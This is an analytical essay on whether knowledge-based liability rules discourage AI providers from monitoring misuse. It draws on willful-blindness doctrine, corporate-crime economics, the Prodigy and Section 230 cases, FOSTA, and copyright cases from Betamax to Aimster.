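# Do knowledge-based liability rules discourage AI providers from monitoring misuse?

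## What the law means by knowing, and how it can penalize looking

Some people use AI models to write malware, run frauds, harass someone or plan an attack. The user is the main wrongdoer, but the company that runs the model may also be liable to the victim under the rules of secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Many of these rules depend on knowledge, so the company usually does not have to pay unless it knew what its customer was doing.

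A company learns about misuse mostly by looking for it. If a rule makes the company liable for misuse it knows about, the company may be safer not looking. American courts encountered this problem with online message boards in the 1990s, while economists were studying a closely related problem in corporate crime. How serious the problem is depends on exactly what counts as knowing and on what a company can do about the misuse it finds.

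### How providers look for misuse

A provider (a company that runs an AI model or an online service which other people use) usually monitors misuse in stages. First, a classifier, often a smaller and cheaper model than the one the customer is talking to, reads prompts and replies and scores how likely each one is to fall into a prohibited category, such as threats of violence or help with weapons. If the score is above a cutoff that the provider chooses, the system flags the conversation or account for review. Raising the cutoff spares reviewers many harmless conversations, such as those with crime novelists and worried parents, but it also misses more people who are planning real harm.

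Many flags never reach a person. The model refuses or the system blocks the reply, and nothing more happens. Human reviewers read some of the rest, along with the account's earlier conversations if the provider has kept them. They may do nothing, warn the user, ban the account or, rarely, refer the matter to the police. Stored records help reviewers recognize misuse, because a single message can look harmless when three weeks of messages from the same account do not. If someone is harmed, the victim's lawyers can demand those records, including the classifier's score, the time of the flag and the reviewer's note.

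### From constructive knowledge to intent

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a former partner and then carries it out. If she sues the chatbot's provider, what she has to prove about its state of mind depends on the kind of claim.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the provider's service caused the harm, and the provider's knowledge is irrelevant. For negligence, she must also prove that the provider owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. Constructive knowledge is about as hard to prove as negligence. It is what a reasonable provider in the same position would have known, whether or not this one did, so a provider gains nothing by leaving flags unread if a reasonable provider would have read them. A provider is reckless if it is itself aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and carries on anyway. Actual knowledge is what the provider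 in fact knew. Intent is the hardest to prove, because the provider must have wanted the wrong to succeed. The Supreme Court adopted a rule of this type in its recent copyright decision, Cox v. Sony.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, uses two American prosecutions to show the difference between knowledge and intent. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. According to the indictment, FedEx kept shipping after several warnings from drug regulators and members of Congress, and even after it learned of arrests and convictions among the pharmacies' owners. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. In the second case, the government accused staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site,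 of editing prostitution advertisements to remove explicit language and coaching advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three more.

The guide concludes that knowledge, even combined with indifference, is generally not enough for secondary criminal liability. FedEx is a slightly imperfect example, because the judge had reportedly also doubted whether prosecutors could prove knowledge. Backpage is a stronger example because its staff had shaped the service around the crime, which is hard to allege of a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use for homework and email.

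Liability rules also differ in what a provider must know. Any provider with a very large number of users has general knowledge that some of them misuse its service. Specific knowledge means knowing which user is doing what. This distinction matters a lot for incentives, probably more than the distinctions between mental states. If general knowledge were enough for liability, every large provider would have it whether or not it monitored, so none could avoid liability by not monitoring. Monitoring produces specific knowledge, so the incentive not to monitor arises mainly under rules that require specific knowledge.

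It is also hard to say what a company knows, because courts have to attribute its people's knowledge to it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One looks to the few people who direct the company, and the other adds together what different employees know. Neither approach clearly covers a flag that no employee has opened. Someone at the provider chose the classifier and its cutoff, but no employee had the flagged user in mind.

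### Global-Tech and the company that never looked

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, if someone believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, courts treat them as if they knew it. The Supreme Court settled the test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, a 2011 patent case. The opinions are available on FindLaw.

The case concerned a deep fryer whose outside stays cool, on which SEB, a French manufacturer, held an American patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had agreed to supply fryers to an American brand. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it was sold without American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patent but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer, and he found no infringement. The Court held that the statute applied only to a company that knew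 it was encouraging patent infringement, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued the American brand.

Justice Alito, writing for eight justices, set two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court meant this to be a stricter test than recklessness, where the defendant merely knows of a substantial risk. It faulted the lower court for accepting a "known risk" as enough and for applying a "deliberate indifference" standard that required no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost. The justices could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

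A provider that never built any monitoring is hard to fit into this test. It surely believes that some users plan violence, but if the claim requires specific knowledge, the belief has to concern the man who planned this attack, and a provider that has never looked has no belief about him. It also hasn't clearly done anything, because failing to build a system is an omission, and the Court's complaint about the missing "active efforts" suggests that an omission is not enough.

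A plaintiff has some room to argue the other way. In a footnote, the Court collected the versions of the doctrine the federal appeals courts had been using, and a few are looser. One court had called ignorance deliberate when the defendant had facts suggesting that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate those facts". A plaintiff could quote that against a provider that ignored a complaint about a named account. It helps much less against a provider that had received no complaint, because even the looser version requires the defendant to have facts that point to a crime.

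Switching monitoring off is an act, but whether it is an act "to avoid learning" depends on the reason, and a provider may have honest reasons, such as cost or its users' privacy. The belief about a particular user is also missing, unless the system had flagged him before it was switched off. The case for liability is clearest when a reviewer sees a flag on a user's account and has a fair idea of what the next messages contain, and a manager tells the reviewer not to open them. A provider falls between these cases if its emails show that it rejected a monitoring proposal because its lawyers feared what the system would find. A jury would dislike those emails, and they would be strong evidence of a deliberate act, but they would do little to prove a belief about any one user.

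The doctrine therefore probably applies to some providers that stop monitoring but to very few that never start. This is unfortunate, because a company deciding whether to build monitoring has to consider that dropping it later could expose it to liability.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none. He added that the blame may depend on why someone avoids learning the truth, and gave the example of a defense lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying. He would have let juries infer actual knowledge from conduct like Pentalpha's. His approach would be better than the majority's for a provider that declines to read private conversations out of respect for its users.

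Perrier would push in the opposite direction. If a company could have learned a fact from its own records with a cheap query that takes milliseconds, he argues, then the decision not to run the query starts to look like deliberate avoidance. He also proposes a way to measure what a company knows. Each method it has for establishing a fact gets the score

score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

where T is the expected time or cost of getting the answer, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the method's overall error rate. The company "knows" the fact if its best available score passes a threshold that reflects the legal standard and the stakes. Say the threshold is 0.8. A search of the logs that takes a tenth of the reference time and is wrong 5% of the time scores 0.86, and the company knows. Move the same logs to slow storage, so that the search takes the full reference time, and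 the score drops to 0.48. The company no longer knows.

This is a scholar's proposal, not the law, and the example suggests a problem with it. Better search tools expand what a company is treated as knowing, so a company that fears liability for that knowledge would have a reason to keep its records slow to search, or to delete them.

### What looking costs under each rule

The incentive is easier to see with a hypothetical provider that has 100 users, each of whom will do $1 million of harm unless stopped. Monitoring would cost $5 million, detect 60 of these users and stop 50. The other ten detected users would still do their harm, for example because a reviewer misjudged the conversation or the ban came too late. The remaining 40 would go undetected. Monitoring is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole, since it would reduce the harm from $100 million to $50 million at a cost of $5 million.

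The provider compares its own costs, which depend on the liability rule. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Liability rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 0 | 15 | Not monitoring |
| Intent | 0 | 5 | Not monitoring |
| Negligence, with monitoring as due care | 50 | 5 | Monitoring |
| Strict liability | 100 | 55 | Monitoring |
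| Strict liability, when records make harm easier to trace | 10 | 20 | Not monitoring |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, a provider that does not monitor pays no damages because it does not know of any particular user's misuse. If it does monitor, it pays for the monitoring system and also pays damages for the ten users it knew about and failed to stop. This assumes that a flag counts as knowledge and that knowledge alone makes the provider liable, without proof that it helped the user in any further way.

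The whole penalty comes from those ten users, because a provider that could stop everyone it detected would pay only the $5 million. The disincentive therefore depends on how much detected misuse the provider fails to stop. A provider that is confident it can act on its flags has less to fear from a knowledge rule than one with more flags than it can handle.

The intent rule also gives the provider no reason to monitor, but it adds no penalty for doing so. The provider did not intend the harm, so it owes nothing whether or not it monitors, and monitoring costs it only $5 million, as it would with no secondary liability at all. Providers also have commercial reasons to monitor, because scandals drive away customers and attract regulators. Suppose that monitoring saves this provider $8 million of such losses. Under the intent rule it monitors, because $8 million is more than the $5 million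 cost. Under the actual-knowledge rule it does not, because monitoring would cost it $15 million in total. A knowledge rule can therefore penalize looking by stopping monitoring that the provider would otherwise have chosen, and in this example it does so whenever the commercial benefit is between $5 million and $15 million.

Willful blindness could make monitoring cheaper than not looking if courts apply the doctrine broadly enough. If a court treated the provider as knowing about all 60 users whom monitoring would have detected, not looking could cost it $60 million. Monitoring becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of such a finding exceeds one in four. On the reading of Global-Tech above, the chance is likely much lower than one in four for a provider that never built a monitoring system.

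Under negligence, the provider would choose to monitor instead, given some demanding assumptions. The provider must owe the victims a duty of care. Courts must regard monitoring as part of reasonable care, and they must accept that the provider handled the ten flagged users carefully even though it failed to stop them. A provider that doesn't monitor pays $50 million because its failure caused only the half of the harm that monitoring would have prevented. The assumption about careful handling matters little here, since a provider that monitored but was careless with all ten users would pay $15 million, still far less than $50 million.

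The assumption that reasonable care includes monitoring matters. If courts instead required care only toward dangers the provider had already noticed, not looking would cost the provider nothing and looking would cost it between 5 and 15. The standard would then be equivalent to the actual-knowledge rule.

Strict liability makes the provider pay for all the harm that happens. Its costs then match society's, so it monitors. Some reform proposals for AI rely on this result, which holds only if victims can trace the harm to the provider even when the provider keeps no records.

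### When the company's own records are the evidence

Victims often cannot connect their harm to the provider. A fraud victim, for example, may not know that a model wrote the emails. Suppose victims can connect 10% of the harm to the provider without monitoring records and 30% with them. A provider that doesn't monitor then pays $10 million, which is 10% of the $100 million in harm. A provider that monitors spends $5 million on monitoring and pays 30% of the remaining $50 million in harm, for a total of $20 million. Monitoring therefore doubles the provider's costs even though it halves the harm.

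Higher damages make this worse. If courts double every award, the comparison becomes 20 against 35.

The point comes from the economics of corporate crime. American law has traditionally held a firm liable for its employees' wrongs regardless of its own fault, and *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified the problem with this rule. Prosecutors often need the firm's own evidence to convict the individual offenders, as Arlen later explained in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, but strict liability will not induce firms to come forward with it.

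Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain how liability can penalize a firm for looking for wrongdoing. They distinguish preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as tighter security at a pharmaceutical warehouse, make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without changing the chance of detection. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. Policing lowers the firm's expected liability by deterring some wrongs, but raises it by exposing the firm to punishment for more of those that still occur.

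In their example a firm that does not monitor has five offending employees, each with a one-in-five chance of detection. Monitoring cuts the number of offenders to three and raises the chance of detection to one in two. If F is the fine for each detected offense and M is the cost of monitoring, the firm expects to pay

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

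Monitoring is not the cheaper choice at any value of F, because having two fewer offenders does not offset the extra exposure on the three who remain.

With different numbers, strict liability does encourage monitoring, but too weakly. Arlen and Kraakman vary the example so that monitoring leaves two offenders and a one-in-three chance of detection. Monitoring then prevents three offenses, but the firm's expected fines fall only from F to two thirds of F. If the fine is three times the harm of one offense, the amount that would make the firm bear the full cost of its employees' wrongs, the firm saves an amount equal to the harm of one offense, while society avoids the harm of three. A larger fine could close the gap, but it would also lead firms to overspend on prevention and produce too little.

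Much of this argument depends on the assumption that a firm's records will reach the authorities. In its defense, Arlen and Kraakman cite subpoenas, rewards for informants and laws that punish managers who fail to report. They also cite the investigation of the trading firm Princeton Newport, in which the government built its evidence partly on the firm's own documents and its recordings of traders' telephone calls. An AI provider's conversation logs are at least as revealing, and a court can demand them in the same way.

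Arlen and Kraakman's analysis otherwise fits AI providers imperfectly, because they had employees in mind. An employer can screen its staff, dismiss them and tie their pay to good behavior, whereas a provider's main sanction is a ban that the user may evade with a new account. Monitoring in the invented example works by stopping people, while in Arlen and Kraakman's analysis it works by deterring them, which requires them to believe that someone is watching. The distinction between prevention and policing still applies to AI providers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is mostly prevention, and strict liability rewards it without any perverse effect. Keeping logs and reviewing flagged accounts is policing, so a provider facing strict liability might invest heavily in refusals and keep as few records as it can.

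Arlen and Kraakman would encourage policing by imposing a duty to monitor. If a firm that monitors properly owes nothing for the wrongs that still occur, its records cannot add to its liability, and a fine on firms that fail to monitor only has to exceed the cost of monitoring. The weakness is that someone has to define proper monitoring. If a court sets the standard too low, firms will monitor too little, and uncertainty about the standard distorts their choices even if courts are right on average. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a duty because even a badly specified one produces some policing, while strict liability may produce none.

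The alternative is to keep strict liability and raise the damages when detection is unlikely. In the invented example, a court would multiply each award by ten if the provider kept no records and by a little over three if it did. The provider's costs would return to 100 without monitoring and 55 with it, so it would monitor. But the court would have to know what share of harm is traced in each case, which requires an estimate of the harm that nobody has traced.

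Very severe penalties do not solve this problem either. Hamdani and Klement, who studied professional firms after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, show that threatening to destroy a firm can discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

### Learning about a risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, reaches a more optimistic result. He considers a party who might cause harm and does not know how serious the danger is, but can find out before deciding how careful to be. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report his finding that strict liability leads to the socially optimal amount of both learning and care.

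Suppose the invented provider does not know whether it has 100 harmful users or four, and thinks the two equally likely. Monitoring still costs $5 million and prevents half of the harm. Under plain strict liability, a provider that doesn't know the number should monitor, at an expected cost of $31 million ($5 million for the system and $26 million for the average harm that remains). A provider that first ran a study would monitor only if it found 100 harmful users, since with four the system costs more than it saves. Its expected cost before paying for the study is $29.5 million, so it would pay up to $1.5 million for the study, which is also what the study is worth to society. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the study is worth nothing to the provider, because doing nothing is the cheapest plan whatever the study finds.

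For negligence, the result depends partly on whether courts judge only the care a company took, or also its decision to stay uninformed. In the same year, Kaplow and Shavell even found that negligence can make people spend too much on information, because someone who learns the required level of care and meets it escapes liability altogether.

Shavell and Arlen reach opposite conclusions about strict liability because they have different kinds of information in mind. In the standard model behind Shavell's result, courts work perfectly, and learning about a danger changes how carefully a company behaves but not its chance of having to pay damages. In Arlen's model, the information is evidence. Misuse monitoring produces both kinds. Aggregate figures on how often users ask for help with fraud are close to Shavell's kind, and a stored conversation with a named customer is close to Arlen's. A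 provider could in principle collect only the aggregate figures, but it would then learn about the risk without being able to stop any particular user.

Who bears the liability also affects who checks the AI system's output. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system that sometimes gives false answers. In their model, making the developer pay gives it a reason to improve the system but weakens the expert's reason to verify the answers. The model covers error rather than misuse, and the expert is an honest user, so little of it applies to users who intend harm.

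Shavell's result assumes that companies care only about average costs and carry no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that a company may then prefer not to know how dangerous it is, even under strict liability. A company that doesn't know can buy insurance that spreads its risk over the possibilities of being safe or dangerous, but if it investigates first, it may learn that it is dangerous and face higher costs from then on. Insurers can weaken this preference by raising premiums for customers with a poor record when they renew policies each year.

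## Prodigy and Section 230: when moderating made a service liable

In the early 1990s American courts had to decide whether an online service is liable when one of its users posts a libel. Defamation law already held a publisher, such as a newspaper, liable for a defamatory statement it printed even if its editors never noticed the statement, but held a distributor, such as a bookstore, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of it. The distributor rule has a constitutional basis. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents, because a bookseller who had to read every book before stocking it could offer few books.

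An online service could plausibly be a publisher or a distributor. Two New York courts decided which by asking how much control the service had over what appeared on it, so a service could lose the distributor's protection by moderating.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

In 1990, Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, called a competing database a "new start-up scam". The competitor sued CompuServe, which carried the newsletter in one of the more than 150 forums it offered subscribers. The 1991 opinion in Cubby v. CompuServe, reprinted in the law-school readings *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, compares the service to a library. The newsletter's publisher loaded each issue straight onto CompuServe's computers, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The court applied the distributor standard and dismissed the libel claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe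 knew or had reason to know of the statements. The plaintiffs alleged that someone had warned CompuServe about the competitor's staff hacking into Rumorville, but the court found this irrelevant because the warning did not notify CompuServe that the newsletter had printed an accusation of hacking.

The rule in Cubby gave much the same incentives as an actual-knowledge rule, even though "reason to know" sounds like constructive knowledge, under which a service normally gains nothing by leaving things unread. The court endorsed an earlier ruling that a distributor of hundreds of periodicals has no duty to monitor each issue, and without such a duty, a service has reason to know only what has already reached it in some way. CompuServe was therefore safe as long as it didn't read the newsletter and nobody complained.

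Prodigy, a competitor with two million subscribers, sold itself as a family service. Its software screened every bulletin-board posting for offensive language, and contracted "Board Leaders" enforced its guidelines and could delete messages. In October 1994, an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud in a stock offering. Stratton Oakmont sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, New York trial judge Stuart Ain (1995) ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. He reasoned that Prodigy had exercised editorial control by using "technology and manpower" to delete messages, even though that control was incomplete.

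Because Prodigy moderated its boards, mainly for bad language and bad taste, the ruling treated it as the publisher of every message on them, including those no moderator had opened. This standard did not require Prodigy to know about a post, so it penalized moderation more harshly than an actual-knowledge rule, under which monitoring creates liability only for the misuse it finds. Prodigy's boards carried 60,000 messages a day, or about 22 million a year. Suppose that one in 100,000 was defamatory and that moderation would have removed half of those. With moderation, Prodigy could have been sued as a publisher over about 110 libels a year. Without it, there would have been about 220, but Prodigy would have been liable only for those it had reason to know about, mostly those that somebody complained about.

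Ain anticipated the objection that services would respond by giving up control of their boards. He wrote that this objection wrongly presumed the market would refuse to pay a service for the extra control and liability. He was right about some services, since parents might well pay more for a screened one. But the price has to cover the liability as well as the moderators, so any service whose customers would pay only enough to cover the moderators would still do better to stop moderating.

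Despite its reputation, the decision did not settle whether Prodigy was liable. The MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that it opened the way to a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had been careful enough. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit before any trial, after Prodigy apologized, according to press coverage listed by the Digital Media Law Project.

### What Congress changed

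Less than three months after the ruling, Representative Christopher Cox described the two cases to the House. He said the law had created "a massive disincentive" for the people best placed to clean up the internet, and he called the result "backward" (Congressional Record, 1995). He and Representative Ron Wyden proposed an amendment to fix it, and nobody claimed the time reserved for opponents. The amendment became Section 230 of the Communications Act, in force since February 1996.

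Two of its provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, deal with different lawsuits. Subsection (c)(2) protects Prodigy if a user sues because it deleted their post. It covers any action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers objectionable. Subsection (c)(1) applies when someone sues over a defamatory post that Prodigy missed. It forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Stratton Oakmont's suit was of this second kind, so it was mainly (c)(1) that undid the ruling.

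Section 230 leaves federal criminal law untouched, along with intellectual property, and copyright has its own safe harbor.

Section 230 plainly ended publisher liability for users' posts, but it was less clear about whether a distributor could still be liable for posts it knew about. Congress could have said only that moderating does not turn a distributor into a publisher. Every service would then have been treated as a distributor, as CompuServe was. A later European rule similarly protects voluntary monitoring without granting general immunity.

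### Zeran and liability on notice

A hoax brought the question to a federal appeals court. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran couldn't change the number because he ran his business from it. He phoned AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones appeared over the next four days. By the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and some callers threatened to kill him.

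Zeran argued that Section 230 abolished only publisher liability, and that AOL was liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this for a unanimous panel. He treated distributors as one type of publisher, so the statute covered both. He also reasoned that a service liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down would remove whatever anyone complained about, true or false, which would give anyone who disliked a post an easy way to suppress it. The service would also stop screening posts, because doing so "would only lead to notice of potentially defamatory material more frequently" and so strengthen the case against it.

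The point about screening is generally right, but it fits Zeran's own case poorly, because AOL learned of the posts from the victim's phone call and not from its own screening. A court could make services liable for what victims report to them but not for what their own screening finds. That rule would do little or nothing to discourage screening, though it might tempt services to make their complaints number hard to find. The danger of over-removal would remain, and it is the better argument for the result in Zeran.

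Another criticism, made in FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, is that the court ironically read a broad free-speech purpose into a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening. Sharp-Wasserman argues that Section 230 made little difference in defamation cases, because courts applying the common law and the First Amendment would probably have reached similar results. *Lunney v. Prodigy*, in which New York's highest court cleared Prodigy under ordinary defamation law in 1999, offers some support for this. If Sharp-Wasserman is right, courts might have removed the penalty for moderating without Congress, but services would have faced several years of uncertainty.

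The immunity left Zeran without a remedy against AOL, which owed him nothing whether it removed the posts within an hour or ignored him for a month. He also complained that AOL kept records too poor to identify the hoaxer, but the court held that the appeal did not raise that issue. AOL therefore faced no liability for the poor records, which left Zeran without an obvious person to sue.

Section 230 removed the liability that services risked by monitoring, but it also removed any liability for failing to monitor. In the invented example of the provider with 100 harmful users, immunity has the same effect as the intent rule. The provider monitors if doing so is profitable, but it has no legal reason to consider the $50 million of harm that monitoring would prevent. A service will therefore moderate if its customers care about safety, but not if it earns its money from the misuse.

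### FOSTA and the return of knowledge

In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit against Backpage, a classified-advertising site, by women whom traffickers had advertised there when they were minors. Backpage's example prompted Congress to pass the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, in 2018.

FOSTA combines several mental states, though it is often described as a knowledge standard. It lets victims sue a service, and states prosecute it, if the service's own conduct violates the federal ban on sex trafficking. That ban generally requires knowledge or reckless disregard, but actual knowledge if the charge is advertising. It also covers anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture. FOSTA also made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum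 sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the conduct contributed to trafficking.

Congress kept the (c)(2) protection for removing posts in good faith, but it doesn't fully protect a moderator. A service that deletes 1,000 suspicious advertisements has a defense against the people who posted them. A victim could still use the deletions as evidence of what the service knew about the advertisements it left up.

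Some services reacted before the law was signed. In March 2018, within days of the final vote in Congress, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in the United States, saying it could not risk liability for users' misuse without endangering the rest of the site. Reddit banned several forums about paid sex the same week. According to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, many operators in the commercial sex market shut down or suspended their American business, or moved it abroad, mainly to Europe.

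Moderation also declined on the advertising sites that competed to replace Backpage, and spam and scams increased. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that tracks the trade, told GAO that these sites may have been unable to attract or afford staff who could screen advertisements as Backpage had. That explanation doesn't suggest that the sites avoided looking at advertisements in order to stay ignorant of their content.

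Prosecutors rarely charged the new crime. GAO found at least 11 federal cases against operators of such platforms from 2014 through 2020, but by March 2021 only one, against the owner of cityxguide.com, included the aggravated FOSTA charge. Officials said that the law was new and could not be applied to earlier conduct, and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked well. One person had sought damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the case. Reason (2021) pointed out that the government had seized Backpage and charged people connected with it before FOSTA became law, so the Backpage prosecution did not need the statute. But Gretta Goodwin, a GAO official, said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that three years might be too short to call the law useless.

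FOSTA could have had a substantial effect despite few prosecutions, since a company may close a service for fear of being charged. The harder problem is separating the law's effects from those of the Backpage seizure, which came five days before the law came into force. GAO concluded that this was impossible for the market as a whole. The same problem applies to the finding that the FBI became much worse at locating victims and traffickers, which the FBI linked to the loss of Backpage because the site had usually answered legal requests for information. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* treats FOSTA as a cautionary tale and cites studies suggesting that the law put sex workers at greater risk by taking away websites they used.

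Craigslist is better evidence, because it acted two weeks before the seizure and gave the bill as its reason. But it was reacting to a package of criminal penalties, civil suits and state prosecutions, and its announcement was about users' misuse in general. Its personals were also free to post, so it could close them with little loss of revenue, which removed the risk whether or not it monitored. The provider in the invented example has no such option. FOSTA therefore supports the claim that the threat of liability makes companies drop risky products, but it is weak evidence that a knowledge standard makes them stop monitoring the products they keep.

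### Text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a service only for information that "another" party provided. It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot writes a paragraph, its provider seems at least partly responsible for creating it. Cox and Wyden both said in 2023 that they did not think the law covers generative AI. At a Supreme Court argument the same year, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a model's output may go beyond what the statute protects.

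An AI company's main replies are that the user is the real author, because the model writes only what the user asks for, and that the statute expressly covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which seems to describe summarizing. The strength of these replies probably depends on the text. Courts have often asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If a user pastes in a false accusation against a neighbor and the model corrects the spelling, the accusation is still the user's. But if the user asks who the neighbor is and the model invents an embezzlement conviction, the model alone supplied the unlawful part, and the defense looks very weak.

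Two early cases left the question open. OpenAI won a libel suit in Georgia in 2025 under ordinary defamation law, and Character.AI relied on the First Amendment when it asked a court to dismiss a suit over a teenager's suicide. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) urged American courts to hold the companies accountable for harm caused by their chatbots' text.

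Section 230 now gives less protection even to the companies it covers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in a case against Meta that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a company therefore cannot appeal immediately if a court rejects its Section 230 defense early in a case. Masnick (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. The case concerned social media, but the ruling matters for any provider that keeps monitoring records, because a longer lawsuit gives the plaintiff more opportunity to demand them.

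For misuse monitoring, who wrote the text may matter less than what the victim blames the provider for. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, for failing to warn her about two men who used the site to find victims. She alleged that the company already knew about them from an outside source. Section 230 did not bar the claim, because she was not suing over anything a user had posted. The court decided only immunity, so she still had to show that the company owed her a duty to warn. A person whose attacker planned the crime with a chatbot could make the same kind of claim, which would depend on what the provider knew.

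## From Betamax to Cox v. Sony: knowledge in copyright law

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so a service that carries pirated songs lacks the immunity that protected AOL from Zeran. Copyright owners can sue it under two forms of secondary liability. Contributory liability covers a company that contributes to someone else's infringement, and for decades the lower courts made it depend largely on what the company knew. Vicarious liability covers a company that has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it, whether or not the company knows about it. Courts developed this second form partly in suits against dance halls whose bands played songs without a license.

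Copyright owners have spent more than forty years suing the companies whose products and services people use to copy songs and films, because the people themselves are numerous and seldom rich. Those companies adapted to each new rule, sometimes by limiting what they knew about their users' copying.

### The Betamax and the moment of sale

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. Owners used it mainly to record television programs they would otherwise have missed, but they could also copy films and keep or sell the tapes. The studios argued that Sony was liable because it must have known that some buyers would infringe.

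The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony in 1984. It borrowed a rule from patent law, under which a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce even though some buyers will use it to infringe. Selling a copying machine is therefore not contributory infringement if the machine is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court held that recording a program to watch it later was such a use. It found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable on constructive knowledge of what its customers might do with the equipment.

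This rule gave Sony no reason to avoid learning how people used the Betamax. Both sides surveyed several hundred owners for the trial, and Sony could have repeated its survey every year without adding much to its liability, because general knowledge of infringement did not count against it. It had no practical way to learn of specific infringements, since its only contact with users was at the sale.

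A service is in a different position because its contact with customers continues. Sony could respond to what it knew only by redesigning the recorder or withdrawing it from everyone, including people who used it lawfully. A service can close one customer's account and keep the rest. It is reasonable to ask more of a service because acting on knowledge burdens it and its lawful users much less. But continuing contact also lets a service learn which customer is infringing, and if it is liable only when it has specific knowledge, it may be better off not finding out. An AI provider whose customers send every prompt to its computers is a service in this sense. A developer that publishes a model for people to run on their own machines is closer to Sony.

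### Napster, Aimster and Grokster

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Its servers kept an index of the files users offered, but the songs never passed through those servers. The record companies sued, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit largely ruled for them.

The court followed the Betamax decision and refused to infer knowledge from the design of the system alone. A service was liable if it had actual knowledge of specific infringing files and could have removed them but did not. Napster had that knowledge, because the record industry's trade association had told it about more than 12,000 files. The trial court had also relied on a document in which a co-founder, Sean Parker, mentioned the need to remain ignorant of users' real names and internet addresses because the users were exchanging pirated music. Companies rarely put such a motive in writing,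 and the document hurt Napster in court, although on its own it proved only general knowledge.

Ignorance would not have protected Napster from vicarious liability. Napster could search its own index and had reserved the right to close accounts, and the court held that it had to use its power to police "to its fullest extent". A service could best avoid both contributory and vicarious liability by having no index to search.

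Napster then had to block the files that the record companies identified. It told the trial judge that its filter could stop 99.4% of them, and she replied that it had to block the rest too. The service shut down in July 2001.

Some of Napster's successors encrypted their users' exchanges. Aimster, which worked through AOL's instant messenger, did this and argued that it could not tell which songs its users were copying. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that willful blindness is knowledge in copyright law, and that a service cannot use encryption to escape liability it would otherwise have. Aimster's tutorial used copyrighted songs as its examples of files to share, and the company produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

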